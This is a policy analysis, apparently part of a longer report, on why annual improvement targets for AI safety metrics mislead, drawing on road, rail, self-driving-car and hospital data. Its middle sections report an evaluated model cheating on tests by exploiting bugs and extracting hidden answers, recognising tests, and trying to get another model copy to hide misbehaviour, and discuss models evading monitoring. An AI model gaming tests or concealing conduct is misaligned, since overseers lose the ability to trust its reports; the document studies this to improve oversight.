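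Recalculating the lines every year also creates a problem similar to the one with moving reference values on the railways. If the rate rose by 10% a year from 3.0 and the standard deviation stayed at 0.5, each year's rate would be less than 0.5 above the previous year's, so the rate could rise by 61% in five years without crossing even the lowest line.

In its online summary of the fourth edition of its Safety Management Manual, ICAO advises organisations to review their indicators and targets periodically to make sure they are still meaningful, and countries to adapt what they measure to their own circumstances. ICAO doesn't require an alert level for every indicator. The advice implies that one standard percentage for every type of incident would be a mistake. That seems right for AI as well, because measurements of common minor failures and rare serious ones differ so much in precision.

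### Europe's road-death target

The EU aims to halve road deaths between 2019 and 2030 but is far behind. The European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026) reports 19,350 deaths in 2025. *România, printre țările din UE cu cele mai multe decese în accidente* (2026), by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that this was 580 (3%) fewer than in 2024 and about 3,400 (15%) fewer than in 2019. Those figures imply about 22,750 deaths in 2019 and a goal of about 11,400 in 2030.

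Sources disagree about how fast road deaths should have been falling. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation, gives 6.1% a year in its *19th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2025). *EU Reports Progress In Reducing Road Accident Deaths* (2026), a dpa-AFX news story about the Commission's mid-term review, gives 4.6%. The difference probably comes from how the annual rate is calculated. A cut of 6.1% each year compounds to 50% over eleven years, while reaching 50% by cutting the same number of deaths each year would take an annual cut of about 4.5% of the 2019 figure. By 2025 the compound path required a total fall of 31%, as ETSC's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026) notes, and the linear path would have required 27%.

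The EU missed both by a wide margin. It would now need cuts of around 10% a year, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Europe is moving at two speeds on road safety* (2026). A long-term goal can become much harder to meet even if it stays the same, because every missed year adds to the reductions required later. A rolling annual target would have the opposite weakness, because it would base the 2026 limit on the 2025 result and not require the EU to make up the earlier shortfall.

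Chance is a minor problem for a total this large. If deaths were independent, chance alone would give the change between 2024 and 2025 a standard deviation of about 200, so the fall of 580 is nearly three standard deviations. The true variation is a little larger because some crashes kill several people, but the 3% fall is still probably real. Railway deaths fell from 841 to 750 in 2024, which is a much larger fall in percentage terms (10.8%) but only about 2.3 standard deviations.

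The same target would be unreliable for a small country. With 50 expected road deaths a year, a country that made no improvement would still meet the 6.1% target about 38% of the time. Pooling AI developers' results would help less than pooling does for European roads. Five developers with 20 incidents each, 100 in total, would meet a joint 10% reduction target about 23% of the time without any real change.

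A collective goal also does not specify which countries should improve. Știrile ProTV reported that Bulgaria had 71 road deaths per million people in 2025 and Sweden had 19. If both halved those rates, Bulgaria would have to prevent about 35 deaths per million and Sweden about 10, but Sweden may already have used the easiest measures. Most European countries have national targets similar to the EU's. Czechia measures its progress against the average for 2017–2019, a steadier baseline than 2019 alone.

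The EU also wants to halve serious injuries, but progress there is much harder to assess. ETSC's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026) says that countries' figures are not comparable, because countries define serious injuries differently, collect the data differently and miss different shares of the injuries. Underreporting is worst for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Counts of AI incidents currently seem more like counts of serious injuries than counts of deaths, since regimes differ even on what qualifies as an incident.

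### Whether the targets save lives

The recent road figures can't show how many deaths the EU's target has prevented. Deaths have fallen since 2019, but safer vehicles, better roads and stricter policing would have reduced them somewhat anyway. Comparing countries with and without national targets would not isolate the target's effect either, because a government that adopts an ambitious target may already have been planning to spend more on safety. The comparison would also have to allow for regression to the mean if governments tend to set targets after unusually bad years.

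Results vary widely even among countries working towards the same EU goal. The European Road Safety Charter reports that road deaths fell by 43% in Poland, 32% in Denmark and 31% in Belgium from 2019 to 2025, compared with 15% for the EU. Something other than the shared target must explain most of those differences.

Railways provide a slightly better comparison, but the results aren't encouraging. In 2014–15 ERA used the national reference values to choose countries with relatively poor safety records for a programme of help. By 2020 it had found no evidence that safety had improved more in those countries than elsewhere, and the gaps between countries were practically unchanged. The programme was short, and a small effect would be hard to detect. But regression to the mean normally makes help for the worst performers look more effective than it is, and even so, no greater improvement was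 visible in the countries that received help.

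## When an AI safety metric changes but safety does not

An improvement target works only if a better figure means a safer system. Chance can make the figure misleading for a year or two, but some distortions persist however much data the regulator collects. The figure may change because people use a product more, the developer reports a different share of its incidents, evaluators revise a test, or a model has learned the test.

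For harm in use, three things determine the expected count:

reported incidents = underlying rate × exposure × share of incidents reported.

Even after dividing by exposure, the observed incident rate is the underlying rate multiplied by the share of incidents reported. If a developer cuts its underlying rate by the required 10%, but better monitoring raises the share reported from 50% to 60%, its observed rate rises by 8% (0.9 × 0.6/0.5 = 1.08). Another developer whose underlying rate stays the same would meet the target exactly if its reported share fell from 50% to 45%.

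### Incidents without a denominator

For most AI products, the regulator can't divide reported harms by exposure, meaning how much the product is used. A doubling of reported harms could mean more failures, more use, or better detection and reporting, as Santoro points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026).

Self-driving cars are the main exception, because companies know how far their cars drive. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that by December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver and had been in 48 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. By June 2026 the totals were 271.3 million miles and 79 crashes, and Waymo had added a fifth city, Atlanta, to its figures. The number of crashes rose by 65% in six months, but the rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 per million miles.

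Some miles are more dangerous than others. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet of average human drivers that drove only in Phoenix moved a tenth of its miles to San Francisco, its injury crash rate would rise by 24% without anyone driving worse. Waymo adjusts its human benchmarks for where its cars drive, and a regulator comparing two years would need to make a similar adjustment.

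Most other AI products have no obvious denominator equivalent to the mile. For deepfakes, it could be the number of files people generate, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which they could do harm, and nobody keeps a register of any of these. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen a candidate, so the number of decisions it affects is unknown.

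Santoro considers health care the hardest case. A regulator could divide harms by the number of outputs the AI system produces, recommendations a clinician responds to, or patient visits in which the system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms could give rates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

The choice of denominator also affects the measured change from year to year. A developer might have 40 incidents in 20 million tasks, each of which needs one call to its model. The next year it again has 40 incidents in 20 million tasks, but customers now give a million of those tasks to an agent that calls the model 50 times per task, so the number of calls rises to 69 million. The rate per task is still 2.0 per million, but the rate per call has fallen by 71%, enough to meet a 10% annual reduction target for more than a decade.

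Developers know a good deal about their own traffic because they bill many customers by it. The bigger obstacle is agreeing on a unit to measure it in. A completed task is probably a better unit than a model call, because a developer can't inflate the count just by splitting the same work into more steps. But a one-line question and a day of unsupervised programming would each count as one task, even though the programming gives the model far more chances to do damage.

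### Better detection and fewer reports

The unreported share of incidents can be large. According to Waymo's page, the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. If police learned of all these crashes, the official count would rise by 47% without any increase in injuries. An AI developer that improved its detection by the same amount would have to cut its underlying incident rate by 39% to show a 10% improvement.

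A target for reducing the number of recorded incidents would penalise the developers that look hardest for problems. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use had uncovered several incidents, and METR regarded this monitoring as a reassuring sign about the company's safety practices. OpenAI could have improved its result against such a target by monitoring less.

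Penalties strengthen the incentive to underreport incidents. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents, a limit of 18 and a fine of $10 million for exceeding it. It could avoid the fine by leaving two incidents out of its count. Its staff could do this without lying, because some incidents are always borderline, and they could attribute two of them to a customer's misuse or another company's software.

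Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that an incident-reporting system for AI has to be "incentive compatible", meaning roughly that people with the information must have good reason to report it. Otherwise a legal duty may produce only superficial compliance. They also warn that broad or vague duties can discourage reporting or swamp the regulator with inconsistent data. This is a problem for an improvement target, which needs a broad definition to get large enough counts.

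### California's disengagement reports

California has more than a decade of experience with a self-reported measure of this kind. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they "disengaged", meaning roughly that the technology failed or a safety driver took over. The press and the industry used the reports to compare companies, although the state Department of Motor Vehicles' release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says they were not designed for that.

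Waymo would have done very well under an improvement target. It reported 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2017, according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*. Waymo (2019) announced that the rate had halved to 0.09 in 2018, and the 2019 rate was about 0.08. Yet when the 2019 figure came out, the company said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities (Claims Journal, 2020).

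Companies also counted disengagements differently. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, listed only those from what it called "planned tests". Nissan left out disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them.

The largest distortion came from Apple, which changed its reporting threshold partway through a year. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) reports that Apple's cars had 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles up to June 2018, or about three per mile. From July, Apple counted only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It reported 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, compared with one every 1.1 miles when all the data are included. The new threshold made the figure look about 1,800 times better.

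Apple disclosed the change, and the narrower definition may well be more useful, but the change made progress impossible to judge. Claims Journal gives Apple's 2019 figure as 118 miles per disengagement, which is about a hundred times better than 1.1 miles but 17 times worse than 2,005 miles.

The metric may also have encouraged less cautious testing. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because safety drivers feel under pressure when they decide whether to intervene. Kyle Vogt of Cruise said the metric led companies to test in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Both men had an interest in discrediting the reports, and Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, found some of the industry's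 objections disingenuous. Neither complaint proves that a driver ever held back, but a company that sensibly decided to train its drivers to take over sooner, or to begin testing in heavy rain, would have reported a worse rate.

In April 2026 the state adopted new rules that replace these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements did not provide meaningful safety insights because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. But the old rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safety required. If even the department came to describe the definition more broadly than the text, it isn't surprising that companies interpreted it in different ways.

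According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. The new measures vary in how much they leave to a company's judgement:

| Measure | What counts | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and the test driver takes over | Considerable, because the company decides whether a malfunction caused the takeover |
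| Hard braking, as proposed in February 2026 | On roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, the car slows by 3 metres per second or more, at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second | Little |
| Police notice | An officer reports a traffic violation by the car | Little for the company, but it depends on how much officers see |

The hard-braking measure is the most precise, but it too creates a perverse incentive, because a company could lower its count by making its cars brake more gently when they should brake hard.

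### Revised scoring

Evaluators revise their methods too, often for good reasons. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures capability rather than safety, but it shows how much a revision can change a carefully produced figure.

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If a correction cut a harmful-answer rate by 20%, and the regulator compared the new figure with an uncorrected baseline, the developer would appear to have met two years of 10% reduction targets without doing anything. If higher scores were better, the same correction and uncorrected baseline would hide a real gain of 25%.

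The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a much larger effect. METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

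| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same set of attempts. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged the model's capabilities partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. A rule that requires a 10% change can't rely on this kind of judgement because it needs a single number.

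Keeping the same scoring rule every year wouldn't completely solve the problem. Under METR's usual rule, an evaluator that got better at spotting cheating would give a lower score to a model that behaved exactly as before. METR also thinks the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recounts in Issues in Science and Technology. The law holds because there is usually more than one way to change a figure, and a target gives people a reason to choose the easiest.

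Under the earlier test rule, a developer could meet the target by making its model refuse harmful requests in general or, with much less work, by training it to refuse the regulator's particular prompts. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 prompts leak into the training data, the old model's 60 failures are spread evenly across the prompts, and the new model learns to refuse all the leaked ones. The new model would then give about 48 harmful answers, the most the target allows, although it is no safer on other prompts.

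According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard tests had accidentally entered the training data, and the Llama 2 report found similar contamination. Both models date from 2023. A newer form of the problem appeared in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model looked for hidden answers without being asked to.

The article also claims that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. That is misleading for most tests, because a model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again. A model can look for loopholes within a task, but it usually can't carry what it learns into next year's test unless the developer uses the results or similar tasks in training.

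Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen used software to do this with its diesel cars, which detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until it was over. For a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of the prompts,

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × failure rate in ordinary use.

If that share rises from 50% to 60%, the observed rate falls by a fifth, and the developer meets the 20% target with no change in the model's behaviour in ordinary use. If the share stays at 50%, the test understates the danger by half but still gives the right percentage change. A rise in test recognition therefore distorts an improvement target more than a constant level does. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test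 environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't estimate how much this changed the results.

METR was reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such signs, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is a serious problem for any target on misbehaviour, because a large fall in detected cases could mean that a model had become safer or that it had become better at hiding them.

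A target could even make the second explanation more likely. Many evaluators look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR credits OpenAI for not training against this reasoning, because that would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. A developer that had to reduce detected deception by 10% a year would have a strong reason to begin such training.

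### Comparing developers, models or services

An improvement target also assumes that this year's figure and last year's measure the same thing. This is often untrue because AI companies change their products so quickly. Suppose a developer offers a chatbot and a riskier agent that can act on a user's computer. If it makes both 20% safer but customers use the agent more, the overall incident rate across the two products could still rise.

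| Service | Last year's uses | Last year's incidents per million | This year's uses | This year's incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18 million | 1.0 | 14 million | 0.8 |
| Agent | 2 million | 11.0 | 6 million | 8.8 |
| Whole company | 20 million | 2.0 | 20 million | 3.2 |

The company's rate rises by 60% even though each service has improved. The regulator could correct for this by applying the new rates to last year's mix of uses. That gives 32 incidents in 20 million uses, or 1.6 per million, which reflects the 20% improvement the developer made.

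However, the public has suffered 64 incidents instead of 40. The company's total is the right figure for judging how much harm it causes, while the adjusted figure is better for judging its safety work. I expect most regulators would prefer the adjusted figure for an improvement target, since otherwise a developer could fail because a useful product became popular. But a regulator that looked only at the adjusted figure would miss a real increase in harm. This method also exempts products in their first year, when people know least about them, because they have no baseline.

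The regulator has to choose whether to test the model alone or the service, which includes any filters around the model. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. The final version is closer to what customers use, while the railfree version better shows what could happen if the safeguards fail. Switching between them from one year to the next would invalidate the comparison, as in the earlier example of a developer that adds its filter only after the baseline test.

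New abilities can also change what a score means. An old model might give 60 harmful answers that are too vague to help anyone, while its successor gives 48 that someone could use to cause harm. The successor scores 20% better but is more dangerous. If it can also control a computer, a test with only written questions will miss its most important new risks.

California's disengagement figures could change even when safety did not, because they covered cars under testing permits but not those under deployment permits. When a company moved a mature service into deployment, its easiest miles could drop out of the figures, leaving those driven by newer and less reliable technology. The current rules cover miles from both testing and deployment.

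### Keeping figures comparable

When the method of measurement changes, the simplest remedy is to run the same test on the old and new models at the same time, with the same grader and scoring rule. A correction like METR's would then apply to both results. The regulator would need continued access to the old model, which developers often withdraw, and would have to check that it was testing the version customers had used.

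Even a perfect rerun can exaggerate the improvement, because the new model may have seen the prompts in training when the old one hadn't. Replacing the prompts removes that advantage, but if the replacements include a jailbreak published last month, the new model may have a defence that the old one had no chance to acquire. The comparison would then fairly measure protection against that attack, but it would be a poor guide to how much safer users are than they were a year ago.

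An article in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that tests should expire unless somebody shows that they still measure what they are meant to. But each expiry would remove a baseline for year-on-year comparison. A regulator could keep a small fixed test for comparison and a changing one to find new dangers, but a pass on the fixed test would gradually mean less.

Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder to train a model towards the test, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising that it is being tested. The prompts also may not stay secret for long. When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's interface, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the prompts pass through the developer's computers. A contract could forbid the developer to keep them, but the evaluator would have trouble checking that it complied. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding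 badly written prompts.

A regulator could fine developers for concealing incidents or reporting them late, but not for the number of incidents. Gailmard and colleagues suggest requiring reports at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reports for milder ones. This is a sensible way to learn about new dangers, but it would produce poor data for an improvement target. There would be too few severe events to show a 10% change, and the number of voluntary reports would depend on people's willingness to report.

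Removing fines may not be enough to stop developers from hiding incidents, because they might still do so if newspapers ranked companies by incident count. The complaints about disengagement reports were mostly about publicity and investors, not penalties. Keeping company figures confidential, as California does with incident reports, reduces that pressure but prevents outside checks.

Independent measurement helps because the developer no longer grades its own model. But METR's evaluation shows how limited that independence can be. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. Even so, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers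 not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An evaluator with stronger legal rights could avoid that problem, but it would still rely on the developer for much of its evidence. METR learned about misbehaviour inside OpenAI because OpenAI chose to share it. METR says that checking whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring requires deep access to internal systems. Issues in Science and Technology recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, so that one captured evaluator can't decide the result. The evaluators would sometimes disagree by more than the required 10%, so the regulator would need to decide whose figure counts before seeing the results.

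## Alternatives to improvement targets

A regulator can press AI developers to make their models safer without comparing this year's safety metrics with last year's. It can set a maximum risk, investigate unusual results, hold all developers to the standard of the best product, regulate how developers manage safety, demand evidence that a system is safe, or rely on publicity and lawsuits. These approaches differ in what they require, how they account for random variation in results, what the regulator must know, and whether a developer with an acceptable record still has a reason to improve.

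### Maximum tolerable levels

A risk threshold is the highest risk that a regulator or company will accept, defined by the likelihood and severity of a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

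If incidents are fairly common, a maximum level is much less affected by chance than an improvement target. Suppose the limit is 3.0 incidents per million uses, so a developer with 10 million uses a year may have 30. A developer with an underlying count of 20 would exceed the limit in about 1% of years, and one with an underlying count of 40 would stay within it in about 6%. A developer with an underlying count near 30 would still have close to an even chance of exceeding it. But a 10% improvement target requires distinguishing 20 from 18, which is much harder than distinguishing 20 from 40.

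Catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to measure their rate by counting them. If no failure occurs in n hours of use, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so confirming aviation's one-in-a-billion figure would take three billion flight hours without a failure. An AI regulator would have to compare the threshold with an estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable estimates the main weakness of risk thresholds, and warn that companies would have an incentive to make their estimates artificially low. As one remedy, they discuss asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. However, errors in the same direction compound. If the total risk is the product of five probabilities and each assessor's estimate is 20% too low, the estimated total will be 67% too low.

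They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs extra safeguards. In December 2025, nine of the twelve published company frameworks contained such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The EU code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use.

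Under both regimes the developer sets the threshold, so it may choose one that is too loose or too vague to constrain it. OpenAI's framework defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but the framework doesn't state what probability of such harm is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% on that criterion. Capabilities are also an imperfect measure of risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that measuring risk by capabilities often leaves out external factors such as the threat landscape, so a model's risk can rise even when its abilities haven't changed.

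Outside proposals are stricter but not much more precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a model as intolerable if it is substantially more useful for a chemical or biological attack than the internet and technical manuals, or if it can persistently deceive its evaluators about its safety. It would leave a safety margin by setting the threshold for autonomy several levels before a model can copy itself. Its examples of numerical thresholds use x, y and z in place of actual percentages.

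How a regulator groups risks also affects how strict a threshold is. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, to simplify licensing. The total allowed risk barely changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million would fail the old rule and could pass the new one. A combined limit for AI would let a developer offset a high risk of cyberattacks with a low risk of biological ones.

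A maximum risk level gives a developer already below it no reason to improve. Many industries therefore add a lower threshold and require any risk between the two to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If a filter would prevent $2 million of harm a year, a developer would probably have to install it at a cost of $3 million a year but not at $100 million. The rule gives little guidance for costs between those two figures, and critics have said it is vague and slows innovation.

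### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time and marks the range in which it normally varies. A result outside the range triggers an inquiry, as crossing an alert level does in aviation. The centre line is usually the average of past results, and the limits are typically three standard deviations above and below it (Mohammed 2008, *Plotting basic control charts*).

English hospitals use a version called the XmR chart, which estimates the standard deviation from the moving range, the difference between each result and the one before it. SPC for Excel's *Ten Things to Know When Using the Individuals Control Chart* gives the formula:

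limits = average ± 2.66 × average moving range.

The constant comes from the normal distribution. Two independent results differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average, and 3/1.128 is 2.66.

A large developer might have 18, 24, 21, 15, 20, 27, 22, 17, 14, 19, 24 and 19 incidents in twelve successive months, while use stayed constant. The average is 20 and the average moving range is 5, so the limits are 20 ± 13.3, or 6.7 and 33.3. A month with 34 incidents would need an inquiry, but one with 30 would not, even though 30 is 50% above the average.

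These limits produce few false alarms. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution and nothing changes, about 0.3% of months will fall outside the limits, and about 3.5% of years will contain at least one false alarm. If the underlying count rises by half, to 30 a month, the chart has an 83% chance of detecting the rise within six months. It has only about a 12% chance of detecting a 10% rise within a year.

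Mohammed notes that cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which add up successive deviations from the expected value, are better at detecting small shifts. If the developer had 24 incidents every month for a year, no month would leave the normal range, but the year's total would be 48 above expectation, or about three standard deviations. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to monitor medical AI, describes a study that used CUSUM on two sets of COVID-19 audio recordings. The study tracked changes in the data instead of counting harms, which could give a regulator earlier warning if data changes and harms are related.

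The regulator needs a run of comparable results from one developer, but it doesn't need a goal or any figures from rivals. Getting comparable results may be the hard part. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024) note in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* that routine hospital data don't fully capture differences between patients, so a chart can flag a surgical team only because its patients have become sicker. A developer whose customers switched from a chatbot to an agent would have the same problem. Frequent model releases also leave less history for calculating the chart's limits.

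### Control charts in hospitals

Many boards in England's NHS have begun to use control charts instead of reports that colour each result red, amber or green, according to the guide *Making data count The Essentials*. But *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 review in which 75 of 217 English hospitals had no control charts in their board papers. The paper's own trial randomly assigned 16 hospitals to receive training in the charts immediately or later. Use of the charts rose by about 30 percentage points in both groups, so the trial found no effect of the training, though it was too small to rule one out.

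A randomised trial provides better evidence that control charts can reduce harm. *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which covered 155,362 patients in 40 French surgical departments. Teams in the intervention group received control charts and regular feedback on their results. According to the review *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, the risk of a major adverse event, such as death or another operation, fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the intervention group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4). That is about one event avoided for every 111 patients.

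Duclos and colleagues also report larger reductions in hospitals that followed the programme closely, but those hospitals may have been better run anyway. The trial tested charts and feedback together, so we can't tell how much the charts contributed. The evidence is still stronger than for most improvement targets, including England's infection targets, which had no comparison group. Schmidtke and colleagues describe another randomised trial in which control charts reduced hospital-acquired infections. In both trials an outside organisation produced the charts, which suggests that an AI regulator should draw the charts itself or hire someone independent.

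The main objection to control charts is that a stable but poor record counts as normal. A developer that averaged 60 incidents a month would have limits of roughly 37 and 83, and could stay between them indefinitely without an inquiry. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* separates the question of whether a process is stable from the question of whether it can reach the level needed. The NHS training programme's summary dashboards also separate the two, with one set of symbols for unusual variation and another for whether results consistently meet the target.

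### Standards set by the best product

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, sets energy-efficiency standards for products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials identify the most efficient product on the market in each category, allow for expected technical progress, and set a standard that manufacturers must reach by a date some years ahead. The standard applies to the sales-weighted average of a manufacturer's products in the category. The government can publicly name a company that falls short and order it to improve.

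This approach puts strong pressure on laggards, and the regulator doesn't have to guess what is achievable because somebody has already achieved it. Many of the products did become much more efficient, although buyers who wanted lower electricity bills would have rewarded some of that progress anyway. The market leader has less to do at first. When it improves, it raises its rivals' future standard as well as its own, so the ratchet effect may be weaker than under a target based only on its own record.

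A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use precisely, so the best result usually comes from the best product, but the lowest AI incident count may come from the luckiest developer. If five developers all have an underlying count of 20, the lowest of their observed counts will average about 15. A regulator that adopted 15 as the standard would be requiring an underlying level that no developer had reached, and each developer would have about an 84% chance of missing it if its underlying count stayed at 20. Basing the standard on the best shrinkage estimate would reduce this error, as would using a large test instead of an incident count.

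A harder problem is choosing the best product, because the safest model may be the least useful. A model that refused every request would give no harmful answers. Top Runner limits such problems by comparing products of similar size and function, but general-purpose models are hard to sort into categories, and the regulator would need to measure usefulness as well as safety. Averaging across products is also less suitable for AI, because electricity saved by one refrigerator offsets what another wastes, but a safe chatbot doesn't help people harmed by the same developer's AI agent.

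Some European transport rules use a weaker version of the idea, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers make similar comparisons, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every developer accepts a small increase in risk over the models already available, the total risk can climb without any single release looking dangerous. Ten successive increases of 5% would raise the total risk by 63%. A standard based on the safest model, rather than on any model already available, would prevent this drift.

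### Duties to run and document a safety process

Management-based regulation governs how a company looks for and reduces risks, rather than the results it achieves. Each company must write its own plan for identifying hazards, put safeguards in place, monitor how well they work and update the plan. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this suits AI better than fixed rules do. AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for one set of design rules or performance tests to cover them all, and developers know more about their systems than the regulator does. Coglianese and Crum accept specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to a request about self-harm with details of a crisis line, and think ordinary performance tests can work for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes.

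SB 53 and the EU code already rely heavily on process duties. An auditor can check whether a company ran its planned tests and acted on the results, and luck has little effect on the finding. Process duties can also address a danger before anyone is hurt. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not identify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. An improvement target based on deaths could not have helped if there had been no earlier deaths.

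There is some evidence from other industries that such duties reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after a federal rule made food-safety planning compulsory for juice producers. However, states that pass pollution-planning laws may differ from other states in ways that are hard to measure. Factories and juice producers also know most of their hazards in advance, while AI developers often discover new ones after release.

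The main objection is that a company can meet a process duty on paper. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that, without continuing oversight, companies may only "go through the motions". In the Arizona crash, for example, the company's safeguard was a human driver who was supposed to take over, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. The duty requires companies to keep looking for risks, which gives them some reason to improve, but it doesn't require fewer incidents. A regulator therefore needs to see training data, test results and internal records as well as the plan, and needs staff who can tell good work from plausible paperwork.

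### Safety cases and independent audits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer starts with a claim, such as that a model will not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and breaks it into smaller, testable claims. The developer might argue that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its safeguards block dangerous requests. Raman and colleagues favour safety cases because they require developers to demonstrate that a model is safe, instead of leaving the government to find the failures afterwards. They also expect the approach to encourage gradual releases, since a developer could make a case for a small group of users before making one for the public.

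Chance affects a safety case only through the evidence, but the effect can be large. If a model gives no harmful answers to 2,000 independent prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.15%, using the 3/n rule. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 different prompts would have a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A good safety case would have to explain what stops such an attacker, for example a system that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

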